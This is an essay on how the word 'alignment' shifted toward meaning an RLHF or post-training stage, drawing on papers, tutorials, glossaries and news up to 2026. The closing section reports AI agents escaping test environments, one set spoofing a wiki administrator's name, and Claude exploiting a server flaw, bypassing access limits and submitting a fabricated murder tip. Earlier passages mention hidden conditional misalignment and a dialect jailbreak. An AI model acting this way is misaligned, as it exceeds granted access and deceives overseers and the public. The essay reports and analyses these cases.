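In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released, Anthropic published its own work with RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in its abstract and then calls it "this alignment training", using "alignment training" and RLHF to mean the same thing.

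"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback", a 2022 paper from Anthropic, reported that small models lost ability after RLHF, a loss known as an "alignment tax". Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as or better than before on most tests, results the paper called "alignment bonuses". It saw "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment", which treats alignment as something a developer either has or has not done to a model.

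Bai and colleagues also called aligned behaviour "just another capability". This is hard to reconcile with the Codex paper, which distinguished misalignment from a lack of ability. If aligned behaviour is an ability, then misalignment is a kind of incompetence, and it should improve rather than worsen as models get larger.

They set a much stricter standard in their discussion of limitations. By "helpful, honest, and harmless" they meant "truly, thoroughly, and fundamentally", not merely in how a model behaved in some settings. They had tested average behaviour rather than the worst cases, and they worried that their methods made models aligned only "on the surface". They had also let the raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and left open how an AI ought to behave.

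Anthropic's researchers also briefly tested code models that they had trained with RLHF on buggy prompts, the kind of test that OpenAI's researchers had used in 2021 to diagnose misalignment. The Anthropic researchers found no benefit from this "alignment training", although they wrote that a fully aligned model should do its best to write correct code even from a buggy prompt.

### Who started it?

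Even alignment researchers have had trouble dating the usage. In an online exchange in 2024, one participant thought that calling models "aligned" had started with OpenAI and ChatGPT, and recalled complaining at the time that it would cause confusion. Another, citing the April 2022 paper, replied that Anthropic's early work on assistants used the word in the same way. The first thought Anthropic had followed OpenAI, and wondered whether the phrase went back to InstructGPT. The January 2022 announcement confirmed that it did. Someone also cited the 2021 Codex paper, but said that it probably wasn't the first instance either.

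When AI companies began to call their models aligned depends partly on which statements count. Of the texts mentioned here, the Codex paper is the earliest in which researchers call a particular model misaligned. OpenAI later told customers in its InstructGPT announcement that a product was more aligned. Anthropic published its HHH definition nearly two months before that announcement, so Anthropic was not simply copying it. ChatGPT then spread the already existing usage.

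Not every specialist objected to calling a model "aligned." In *Defining alignment research*, Richard Ngo (2024) argued that "alignment" is primarily a property of AI systems and only secondarily a label for research. On that view, it makes sense to ask whether a model is aligned, and the difficulty is in what a company accepts as evidence.

### What the companies mean in 2026

OpenAI now publishes a Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company did this because, as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values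 well enough to use good judgement where their instructions do not cover the situation, while remaining under human oversight.

OpenAI described this as part of its work on "value alignment", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The phrase is Russell's, but the new Spec is founded on faithfulness to intent, which is closer to Christiano's view. The Spec is also more specific than InstructGPT was about whose intent counts. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. OpenAI's limits should therefore prevent a user from getting help with a crime, whereas InstructGPT would usually have complied.

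OpenAI's stated aim concerns what its models understand and do, whatever the training method, so "RLHF" could not replace "value alignment" here. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relayed a Reuters report that current models do not yet fully meet the revised Spec and that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help them absorb its principles. Developers still train models on human preferences, as Lambert noted in March, but OpenAI uses "alignment" for a standard that its models fall short of even after training.

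In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions of the Spec and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. A smaller change affects the vocabulary of 2021. The Spec now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

凤凰网 likened the revision to Anthropic's practice of guiding its models with a "constitution", a written set of principles that also makes the models' values easier to see. This is a considerable change from 2022, when Anthropic's raters decided what "helpful" and "harmless" meant with each choice they made. Outsiders can read a written standard and check a model against it, which they could not do with the private judgements of a few dozen contractors.

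Researchers still use the three adjectives, and "HHH" can now refer to a type of training data. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on such data after the models had developed emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on something narrow, such as insecure code. They report that common remedies can hide the misalignment until a particular context triggers it. Bai and colleagues had feared a similar problem when they wrote of models aligned "on the surface".

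## What technical blogs and newsletters taught after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT without a research paper, so anyone explaining why it was so much easier to use than earlier language models had to work from other documents. OpenAI said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data, so the InstructGPT paper became the main source for many tutorials. AssemblyAI's *How ChatGPT actually works*, published on 23 December 2022, told readers that it pieced its account together from published research.

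Bloggers had plenty of published research to draw on. In May 2023 the engineer Chip Huyen published a guide to RLHF, which she ended by marvelling at how much companies "(used to) share". OpenAI had written 68 pages on InstructGPT and DeepMind 120 on its model Gopher, and Anthropic had released 161,000 of its comparisons of model responses. Writers who used these sources also picked up their vocabulary. Hugging Face's tutorial uses "align" only as a verb, but its reading list credits the InstructGPT paper to the "OpenAI Alignment Team".

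### Twelve explanations

The table below classifies twelve texts by the four uses of "alignment". Hugging Face published its tutorial on 9 December 2022, with Lambert as lead author. That month, Scott Alexander wrote about ChatGPT's failures in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten. AssemblyAI, which sells speech-recognition software, followed its December post with a longer guide, *The Full Story of Large Language Models and RLHF* (Ramponi, 2023). Raschka's guide and Cameron Wolfe's *The Story of RLHF* were both written for newsletters.

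The later texts are mostly for students. *Model Alignment, Prompting, and In-Context Learning* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) is a chapter from a standard textbook on language technology, and *Post-training* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) is a version of that chapter from seven months later. Xiao and Zhu first posted their textbook in January 2025. The remaining two are IBM's *What is LLM alignment?* and a set of university slides, *Instruction tuning & alignment* (Vu, 2026).

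| Date | Source | Words that define or place alignment | Use | Anything besides fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2022 | Hugging Face | "begin to align a model … to that of complex human values" | Tool | No |
| December 2022 | Astral Codex Ten | "threw the best alignment techniques they knew of at the problem" | Wider-problem | Yes: AIs that can "just skip" RLHF |
| 23 December 2022 | AssemblyAI | "the extent to which a model's goals and behavior align with human values" | Tool | Yes: interpretability |
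| May 2023 | Huyen | Does not use the word | None | Not applicable |
| 3 May 2023 | Ramponi | "An LLM is considered aligned if it can successfully adhere to these general guidelines" | Tool | Yes: preventing misuse |
| 2023 | Raschka | "the alignment stage hones the LLMs to respond more helpfully and safely" | Training-stage | No |
| Undated, after July 2023 | Wolfe | "teaching an LLM to produce output that aligns with human desires" | Training-stage | No |
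| January 2025 | Jurafsky and Martin | "Together we refer to instruction tuning and preference alignment as model alignment" | Training-stage | No |
| January 2025 | Xiao and Zhu | "in the alignment stage, we align the LLM to user instructions, intents, and preferences" | Training-stage | Yes: prompting and rescoring answers |
| August 2025 | Jurafsky and Martin | "methods designed to adjust LLMs to better align them to human needs" | Training-stage | No |
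| Undated, late 2025 or after | IBM | "the discipline concerned with ensuring that the outputs … are aligned with human values" | Wider-problem | Yes: pretraining data, interpretability, existential risk |
| Spring 2026 | Vu | "Today's lecture: AI alignment pipeline" | Training-stage | Yes: pretraining is the first step |

Half of the twelve posts treat alignment as a stage or a sequence of stages in building a chatbot, and none defines it simply as RLHF. The three tool uses all date from the first six months after ChatGPT's release, and the training-stage uses all came later. Perhaps the word narrowed as the explanation became routine. But the sample is small and was chosen to include well-known posts and some that contrast with them, so another dozen could easily give different proportions.

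A count of the term across thousands of papers or course pages would be a much better test, but nobody appears to have published one. Someone would have to read each sentence to decide which meaning fits, because "alignment" can mean a problem in one sentence and a training stage in the next.

### One paper, two explanations

AssemblyAI introduces alignment before describing ChatGPT's training. It defines a model's capability as how well the model optimises its objective function, the formula it is trained on, and says that alignment concerns whether this formula matches what people want. Suppose a program sorts photographs of birds into sparrows and robins. Engineers might train it to reduce log loss, which measures how good its probabilities are, although they want it to name the birds correctly. A program with a low log loss that still names many birds wrongly is capable but misaligned.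 This example involves neither language nor human feedback.

The post then applies the idea to GPT-3, which was trained to predict text. A model trained this way cannot distinguish important errors from trivial ones. Given "The Roman Empire [blank] with the reign of Augustus", it might fill in "began" or "ended", since both are likely words. (AssemblyAI calls both versions historically correct, but the Republic ended, not the Empire.) The post lists four symptoms of misalignment in language models: they ignore instructions, make things up, produce biased or toxic text, and are hard to interpret. The last does not follow from AssemblyAI's own definition, since a model could do exactly what people want without anyone understanding how.

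AssemblyAI then presents RLHF as a way to reduce these problems. After explaining the procedure, it asks, "is RLHF actually doing a good job in aligning language models?" It points out that OpenAI compared the final model with one that had only had supervised fine-tuning. The final model had also benefited from many extra hours of human work, so a fairer test would have had the contractors spend those hours writing more example answers for the supervised model. Without that test, nobody could say how much of the improvement came from RLHF.

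The question would make no sense if alignment meant RLHF, so the post clearly treats RLHF as a tool for alignment. The post is less reliable on history. It calls ChatGPT the first model in production to use RLHF, although OpenAI had made InstructGPT its default model eleven months earlier.

Raschka worked from the same OpenAI paper and describes much the same procedure, but in his guide "Alignment" first appears as the third item in a list of training steps. He says people commonly regard the last round of fine-tuning as the "alignment" step because its main purpose is to align the model with human preferences. The quotation marks suggest that he is reporting other people's usage, but he doesn't use them in the list, which is the part readers are most likely to remember.

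The rest of the guide explains how to carry out the step well. Raschka describes how Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and combined their scores. Meta also put the model through five rounds of RLHF. In some of them, it had the model generate several answers to a prompt, then trained it on the one with the highest reward. Raschka then summarises six alternatives to standard RLHF, including DPO and methods that replace human raters with an AI model. All six are ways of fine-tuning, and he compares them mainly on how well they perform and how much work they take.

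Raschka remarks that studies of human preference only partly capture safety and truthfulness. He doesn't go on to ask whether the alignment step really aligns a model, which is reasonable in a guide to training methods. A newcomer would still learn from his list that ChatGPT has been through alignment, whereas AssemblyAI leaves open how far it is aligned.

### Doing without the word

Huyen covers the same material in more mathematical detail without needing the term "alignment". Huyen calls the pretrained model an "untamed monster", which supervised fine-tuning makes "somewhat socially acceptable" and RLHF makes "customer-appropriate". The comparison refers to a popular cartoon of a shoggoth, a tentacled creature from horror fiction, wearing a smiley face.

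Huyen also explains well how a safety method ended up in product tutorials. OpenAI began to study learning from human preferences when robotics was its main project, and the story at the time was that this was crucial for AI safety. But human preferences turned out to make better products too, "which attracted a much larger audience". The tutorials were for that larger audience, most of whom wanted to know why the product was good.

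Huyen's guide includes an example from Anthropic's data in which a user asks how to get a dog high. The rater preferred an answer that claimed not to understand the question over one that said a dog should experience the world sober. Huyen prefers the second answer and concludes that no single formula can capture human preferences.

Wolfe starts from the everyday meaning of "alignment." Researchers often scored older summarisation programs with ROUGE, which counts how many words a summary shares with one that a person wrote. Wolfe describes a "misalignment" between that score and what people care about, the quality of the summary. He finds another between predicting the next word and writing something useful, and concludes, "We need to align the LLM." RLHF then looks like the natural solution, because it trains the model on people's judgements of quality. In this sense, any training target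 closer to what people want counts as progress on alignment.

Wolfe lists helpfulness, safety and factuality as common criteria for an aligned model, and says that developers can align a model by applying supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF. But Huyen's guide includes OpenAI results in which the model made things up more often after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone, although raters preferred it overall. By Wolfe's criteria, RLHF therefore made the model less aligned in terms of factuality, a conclusion that is confusing if "alignment" means RLHF itself rather than the goal.

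### IBM's broader and stranger version

IBM's explainer for beginners keeps the wider meaning of alignment. It describes alignment as a field meant to make chatbots more predictable now and reduce existential risk later. In a question-and-answer section, IBM says nobody can know for certain whether alignment can stop an AI apocalypse. IBM advertises its AI governance software on the same page, so it has a commercial reason to present alignment as a large and continuing problem.

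IBM's page divides alignment methods by stage of training. It uses "outer alignment" for fine-tuning a model after pretraining and "inner alignment" for building good behaviour into the pretraining itself. Alignment researchers already used these terms for two parts of the alignment problem. For them, outer alignment is about whether the training objective captures what people want, and inner alignment is about whether the trained model pursues that objective. A reader who learned the terms from IBM would misunderstand much of the research.

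IBM's main example of work on pretraining is a 2025 paper, "Safety Pretraining". "Safety Pretraining" measured how often attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers succeeded after further fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics. With ordinary pretraining data, 38.8% of attacks worked. Removing all text with any safety risk raised this to 43.8%, apparently because the model had never seen such material and did not learn how to respond to it. Rewriting mildly risky text to add ethical and historical context lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding dialogues about why certain topics are harmful lowered it to 20.0%. Also steering the model away from risky continuations while it answered lowered it to 8.3%.

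These results matter for the use of "alignment" to mean a training stage, because most of the improvement came before fine-tuning began. Fine-tuning changed GPT-3 a lot, so IBM is too dismissive when it describes fine-tuning as "just a thin layer of censorship" over what a model learned in pretraining. But IBM also cites research showing that a small amount of further training can undo fine-tuning's effects.

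### How tutorials became lecture slides

A Princeton course introduced AI alignment in autumn 2022. The lecturers asked GPT-3 for great investments with no risk at all. Depending on the text they put before the question, it recommended a house, recommended gold, silver and cryptocurrencies, or declined to comment. They offered "helpful, honest, harmless" as one way to make alignment concrete for language models, and said that alignment mostly does not concern malicious use or a simple lack of ability. Before discussing any remedy, they looked for the cause of the problem, starting with the fact that GPT-3 was trained to do a sophisticated version of autocomplete.

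Teachers could borrow from the new tutorials for lectures on ChatGPT, and in doing so pass on doubts about RLHF as well as the method. Diyi Yang's *Learning from Human Feedback*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, credits the Hugging Face post and an earlier Stanford lecture. The slides follow the post's three steps and repeat its warning that a model can learn to get high scores from the reward model by producing gibberish. Yang added questions about who gives the feedback and whose values it represents.

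*Post-Training for Alignment with User Intent*, a lecture by Bunescu at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, shows three stages that produce a "Pretrained Model", an "Instruct Model" and an "Aligned Model". Any model that goes through the last stage is therefore called "aligned", however it behaves afterwards. The reading list includes Jurafsky and Martin's chapter and a post from Wolfe's newsletter, so students looking for a second explanation would find much the same vocabulary.

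Bunescu's slides have the heading "Language Modeling ≠ Assisting Users". The same heading appears in *Fine-tuning and Alignment* (Heintz, 2026), a lecture at Linköping University in Sweden that credits slides by colleagues there, at the University of Pennsylvania and at Carnegie Mellon. Under it, Heintz cites OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper and adds that language models "are not aligned with user intent". Lecturers had classes to teach and reused good slides that were already available, so a few sentences and one diagram from that paper spread widely without anyone having to decide to redefine alignment.

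### The LessWrong dispute

Specialists disagreed about the label too. On LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, users can edit the short descriptions of topic tags. One user changed the description of RLHF to call it an alignment technique. An editor called RobertM reversed the change, and the user asked why.

RobertM objected that the new sentence was bad English and, more seriously, that the phrase "alignment technique" would leave a newcomer with a "thought-terminating mental placeholder". People broadly agree on what a machine-learning technique is, but not on what makes something an alignment technique. Readers mostly learn from the label how a particular community regards RLHF, and almost nothing about how it works. RobertM did not object to saying that some of RLHF's inventors saw it as an early step towards harder alignment problems, because that is a claim about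 their motives.

Another user thought the label was obviously right, since companies use RLHF to push models away from bad responses and towards good ones, and that only someone with an outdated "science fiction idea" of alignment could object. The user who had made the edit defended it differently, defining an alignment technique as one that people invented to align AI with our values and reduce existential risk. A technique could meet that definition without working, so on this view, critics of RLHF were disputing whether it succeeds, not whether it is an alignment technique.

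The edit's two defenders illustrate RobertM's point. They agreed on the phrase but meant different things by it, since one judged the technique by its effect on today's chatbots and the other by its inventors' purpose. But their position is also reasonable, because someone can call RLHF an alignment technique and still treat alignment as unsolved. Scott Alexander did this in Astral Codex Ten. He counted OpenAI's methods among the best alignment techniques available and then argued that they did not work very well. ChatGPT would still reveal nuclear secrets, he wrote, if someone asked in the cutesy dialect of an internet subculture.

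GreaterWrong, which mirrors the forum, still shows RobertM's version of the *RLHF* page's description, last edited by RobertM on 2 October 2024. It calls RLHF "a machine learning technique" whose training signal uses human evaluations of a model's outputs, and doesn't mention alignment.

### Has "post-training" replaced "alignment"?

In January 2025, the title of a chapter in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook began with "Model Alignment". By August it was "Post-training: Instruction Tuning, Alignment, and Test-Time Compute". Test-time compute is the extra computation a model does while answering. The chapter still had the newer title when a 2026 course assigned it.

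The text changed less than the title. In both versions, "model alignment" covers instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on instructions) and "preference alignment". In January, Jurafsky and Martin wrote that developers often implement preference alignment with RLHF or DPO. In August, they wrote that people sometimes call it RLHF or DPO. This change linked preference alignment slightly more closely to RLHF, even though "alignment" no longer came first in the title. They also define a base model as one that has been pretrained but not yet "aligned", which treats alignment as a step that developers complete.

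Other teaching material has moved in the same direction:

- Stanford (2025) put instruction tuning and "Preference Alignment" under the heading "Post-training" in the last lecture of an introductory course.
- Stanford's *Post-Training, RLHF, and DPO*, a set of notes on a guest lecture, lists the training stages without calling any of them alignment.
- Georgia Tech devoted a whole lecture to post-training in spring 2026, although the phrase "alignment tax" survives inside it.
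- Mueller and Gao (2026), in *Post-training*, a lecture at Boston University, told students that post-training "aligns" a model to be more helpful or better at following instructions.

Publishers also use the term "post-training", as in No Starch Press' technical book *The Craft of Post-Training* (2026). Lambert's 2022 tutorial had only RLHF in its title, but his 2026 lecture was on "reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training". RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, part of the course for his textbook, has the heading "Post-training makes it answer like a chatbot".

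The older name, "alignment", is still in use. Heintz's lecture of March 2026 has "Alignment" in its title and "Post-Training" on a slide. Vu shows a diagram with pretraining and post-training, then introduces the "AI alignment pipeline", consisting of pretraining, instruction tuning and RLHF. In October 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* still referred to "alignment-specific stages" of training, while noting that developers also use fine-tuning for many other purposes. In this material, "post-training" has mostly taken over as the name for everything after pretraining. "Alignment" remains a common name for the part that uses human preferences, and "align" is still a common verb for what the whole process does.

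"Post-training" is a better name for the stage after pretraining because it refers only to when the training happens, so it also covers training on problems with checkable answers. The name also makes it easier to talk about alignment work done during pretraining, which would be a contradiction in terms if "alignment" meant the later stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers added more positive writing about AI to the pretraining data. After the usual fine-tuning, these models behaved better than models that had received only the fine-tuning. Changing just the last 10% of base-model training was enough to get most of the benefit.

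### The equation in scholarship

Research papers use the narrow sense too. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) is about the open problem of aligning systems more capable than people, which it calls "superalignment". Yet it also uses "alignment" for a routine step in training present models, which it divides into pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and "alignment from human preference data".

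*Decoding Alignment*, a survey Ilias Chalkidis published in August 2025, opens by treating alignment, "primarily in the form of" RLHF, as central to post-training. "Primarily" leaves room for other methods, so "alignment" here refers to a stage of training. A footnote limits the survey to language models but adds the broader claim that AI alignment at large follows similar principles and techniques. Researchers who work on mathematical theories of goals, or who try to infer a model's intentions from its internal workings, would hardly recognise their methods in that description.

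However, Chalkidis does not defend the companies. He examined public documents on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and asked ten questions about each family. The questions covered what objectives the developers chose, who chose them, what happens when those objectives conflict, and how the companies recruited and trained their raters. He found that all the developers define alignment around helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but they rarely explain which should take priority when they conflict, and it is often unclear who decided.

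Chalkidis calls the result "corporate alignment", meaning that models serve objectives that suit a company's product and may not match the interests of society. He argues that the word "value" often makes narrow service goals sound like universal human values. He thought the field was "almost stuck in the same place" as in 2021, when Anthropic's researchers proposed their three adjectives. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values more than a year after the survey. Chalkidis accepts the training-stage meaning of "alignment" but still asks the old question of whose wishes a machine should follow. His survey does not cover whether fine-tuning could ever be enough.

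Chalkidis also graded how much each company disclosed, from no information to a complete account. Only the early documents on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama scored well, and disclosure then fell sharply or stopped. In their most recent documents, OpenAI and Anthropic did not say how they used human feedback, or whether they used it at all. He suggests several reasons besides secrecy, including a shift of attention towards reasoning and the growing use of feedback from AI models. As a result, the best public account that people writing explanations can use of how a company aligns a chatbot is several years old. When Jurafsky and Martin revised their chapter in August 2025, they still opened it with GPT-3's mistakes from the InstructGPT paper.

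## What the general press told its readers

Newspapers and magazines had less reason than the tutorials to treat alignment as a step in training, because few of their readers wanted to build a chatbot. Most of the definitions below are broad. The narrower ones come from consumer-technology and business publications, and even those don't equate alignment with RLHF. The selection is small, so it shows which meanings a general reader could find but not how common each was.

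### A column from December 2022

Thirteen days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained alignment in the Quanta Magazine article *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* She began with an old computer on which she could enter "DWIM", short for "Do What I Mean", after mistyping something, and the machine would try to work out what she had intended. In her account, alignment is the modern version of this problem. In one of her examples, a programmer connected a Roomba vacuum cleaner to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions with the front bumper, and the Roomba then always drove backwards.

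Mitchell then explained why some researchers consider such mistakes an existential risk. They draw on two ideas from Nick Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that an intelligent agent will seek survival, self-improvement and resources, because these help it achieve whatever goal it has. If both are true, a superintelligent machine told to make paper clips might use up the world's resources making them. Mitchell's use of "alignment" for the wider problem appeared in the same month as the first tutorials on ChatGPT.

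Mitchell doubted the theory, arguing that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence that waits for people to insert its goals. In her view, human intelligence depends on people's goals, sense of self and culture, so a generally intelligent machine would probably also have to develop its goals through some kind of upbringing. She concluded that nobody can define the alignment problem properly without a better theory of intelligence. But Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible in principle, so evidence about humans cannot refute it, though it may show that the thesis is a poor guide to the machines people actually build.

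Mitchell's column never mentions RLHF by name, but it describes an early case of it. Researchers taught robots to do backflips by showing people short clips of the attempts and asking which looked best. Mitchell presents this as inverse reinforcement learning, one of the techniques in Russell's programme. She quotes Brian Christian's hope that researchers could replace "backflip" with something vaguer, such as "helpfulness" or "kindness", which is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic had already tried with chatbots. Mitchell thinks he underestimates the difficulty. People want a truthful assistant, for instance, but also want it to protect privacy and avoid insulting anyone. Her readers therefore learned about the method as a promising but doubtful tool for alignment.

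### What the glossaries put under "alignment"

TIME's 2023 article *The A to Z of Artificial Intelligence* calls the alignment problem "one of the most profound long-term safety challenges in AI". The entry says that today's AI cannot overpower its designers, but future systems might, and current training methods could then lead them to harm humanity. It describes the problem as unsolved and "not even fully-understood".

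That TIME entry doesn't mention RLHF. A separate entry presents RLHF as a tool for achieving alignment, calling it one of OpenAI's "favored methods for solving the alignment problem". It adds that some researchers fear RLHF only makes powerful systems look polite. TIME's entry on data labelling covers the Kenyan workers who read and labelled violent and sexual text so that ChatGPT would avoid it. The entry treats their work as a labour issue and doesn't connect it with alignment.

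Axios' *All the AI terms you need to know* (2023) defines alignment as how well an AI system's goals match those of its builders. It also lists "failures of alignment" among the possible causes of existential risk. The definition is broad, but it considers only the builders' goals, not those of users or anyone else, and doesn't mention that whose goals should count is disputed.

A glossary in The Conversation describes the alignment problem as a discrepancy between the objectives people intend for a system and its output. Its example is from 2015, when Google Photos tagged pictures of black people as "gorillas". That program sorted photographs, so alignment here must cover more than chatbots. The example also treats bias as an alignment problem, whereas Mitchell had kept the two apart. She grouped bias with job losses and misinformation, and wrote that the people most worried about such harms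 overlap little with those who worry about alignment.

The Google Photos case may not be a failure of alignment. If the program simply lacked the ability to recognise people reliably, the Codex paper would class it as incompetent rather than misaligned. The case is a better example of misalignment if the fault lay in the training objective. An objective that penalises every wrong label equally discourages the mistakes people find most offensive no more than any others.

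Khan and Skillings give the clearest narrow definition in *Your AI Glossary*, a list of 54 terms for the consumer-technology site CNET. Their 2026 version defines alignment as "tweaking an AI to better produce the desired outcome", which can mean anything from moderating content to keeping conversations with people positive. It covers hostile superintelligence under "AI safety" instead. Quanta Magazine's *What the Most Essential Terms in AI Really Mean* (2025) does not include "alignment" among its 19 terms. It mentions RLHF under "pretraining", as the technique OpenAI used to make a model better at chat.

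These glossaries had to put the same few subjects somewhere, and they divided them differently:

| Glossary | Meaning of "alignment" | Where it covers making chatbots behave | Where it covers danger to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | A long-term safety problem | RLHF; foundation model | Alignment; paperclips; X-risk |
| Axios | Whether builders' and systems' goals match | GPT (as "fine-tuning") | Existential risk |
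| The Conversation | A gap between intention and output | Responsible AI | Nowhere |
| Quanta Magazine | No entry | Pretraining; bias | Nowhere |
| Khan and Skillings | Tweaking an AI | Alignment; guardrails | AI safety; foom; paperclips |

Only the CNET glossary uses "alignment" for making chatbots behave and a different term for danger to humanity. It also treats alignment as something people do, whereas in Axios and The Conversation it is a match between two things, which developers may fail to achieve however hard they work. In CNET's sense, a company that has finished tweaking its model has done its alignment, even if the model still pursues the wrong goals.

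Khan and Skillings's definition is too short to show whether they had RLHF in mind. "Tweaking an AI" also describes supervised fine-tuning, or a change to the instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. Readers could conclude from their list that alignment is routine product maintenance, but not that it is the same as RLHF, because the list has no entry for RLHF.

### Definitions for managers and voters

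Two pages called "What is AI alignment?" gave readers different explanations. The one from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) defines alignment as making sure that a system's goals and behaviour match what people actually want, even in new situations, which includes preventing deception and unsafe shortcuts.

ITPro's *What is AI alignment?* is for people who buy software for companies. Its main example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI loosened the limits on its output. ITPro warns that a misaligned chatbot could damage a firm's reputation and cost it money. The article emphasizes what a product might say to a customer, but it doesn't limit alignment to RLHF. It also cites Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay, which is older than any chatbot trained with RLHF.

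Politics also brought the word to new readers. In an opinion piece prompted by the American dispute over "woke AI", Carvao (2025) called alignment "the technical process of encoding goals and, with them, human values into AI models". Like the CNET definition, this describes alignment as an activity, and a reader could easily mistake it for a training stage. But Carvao starts from research into how models work internally, which is a different approach from asking people to rate the models' answers.

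### The Shoggoth drawing

Some people first came across RLHF in the shoggoth cartoon that Huyen's guide draws on. It shows a language model as a tentacled monster wearing a smiley-face mask labelled "RLHF". nbaradar's *The Original Posts* traces the cartoon to a Twitter user called Tetraspace in December 2022. According to hedonicescalator's *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, Tetraspace wanted a recognisable image for something "inhuman and incomprehensible". The point was that RLHF had made language models more pleasant to use but only masked their alien nature.

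Shoggoths come from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, where they build cities for masters who control them by hypnotic suggestion. After millions of years, some develop minds of their own and rebel. The story fits the older worry about advanced AI, because the masters' control works for a very long time before it fails. But hedonicescalator observes that people who describe the cartoon often leave out this backstory, and without it the mask is the only kind of control a viewer sees.

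TIME gave the shoggoth a glossary entry, which dates the cartoon's popularity to early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot abused and threatened users. Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, told the magazine that companies were "putting a nice little mask" on systems that were not becoming any less alien. Leahy said the smiley face stays on unless someone pushes too far or enters an unexpected prompt.

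The cartoon also reached newspaper columnists. After Bing told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that it wanted to be "free" and "alive", a friend in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth". Farrell and Shalizi repeat this story in *Behold the AI shoggoth*, an essay for The Economist, and argue that language models are related to much older systems, markets and bureaucracies. In their view, people have lived with shoggoths for a long time, and the mask hardly matters.

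The mask is labeled "RLHF", not "alignment", so viewers have to decide how the two are related. Someone who already equates alignment with RLHF will conclude that alignment is cosmetic. Someone who thinks alignment concerns what a system is really trying to do will see the monster as the problem and the mask as at best a start. Others might decide that the mask works well enough, since most customers never try hard to get past it.

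TIME defined alignment separately and presented RLHF as one method for achieving it, which gave its readers some help that people who saw only the picture didn't have. The picture also isn't evidence for any of these conclusions. It depicts training as superficial, but a friendly answer would look the same whether training had changed a model deeply or only on the surface.

### "Misaligned" in the news of 2026

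By early September 2026, reporters could describe three major cases of AI agents escaping from closed test environments and taking unauthorised actions, according to Moody (2026) in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, an article for the technology site Techdirt. In one of them, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. They made an account whose name looked identical to the administrator's but had a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin "e".

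Moody objected to the word "rogue", which he thought made good headlines but treated software as a person and obscured the important issues. Techdirt filed the article under "alignment". The same split between headline words and specialist words appeared the next month, when Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had acted in unintended ways on real websites.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) came out on 9 October, also under the heading "Alignment". It describes four kinds of behaviour:

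- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to escape the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic judged these cases much less severe "from an alignment and security perspective" than incidents it had reported in July and September. In this usage, misalignment has degrees, which a company can judge afterward from what a model did.

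Headline writers used plainer words. Engadget published Moon's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (2026), Fox Business published Sinkewicz's *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (2026), and Futurism published Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). All three headlines describe an act without diagnosing it.

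Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, uses neither "misaligned" nor "RLHF". It describes models "acting in unintended ways" and quotes Anthropic's plan to change its training to reduce "further misbehavior", without naming a training method. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, similarly mentions "unruly behaviour". The Associated Press report conveys that training affects how a model acts, but does not connect the word "alignment" with RLHF.

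The Associated Press gave enough detail for a reader to ask whether Claude was misaligned. Testers had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders. Prokerala reports that Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". If Claude was trying to do what the testers wanted and misjudged which pages were suitable, it was aligned in Christiano's 2018 sense. Inventing evidence about a murder is harder to excuse if alignment requires beneficial goals.

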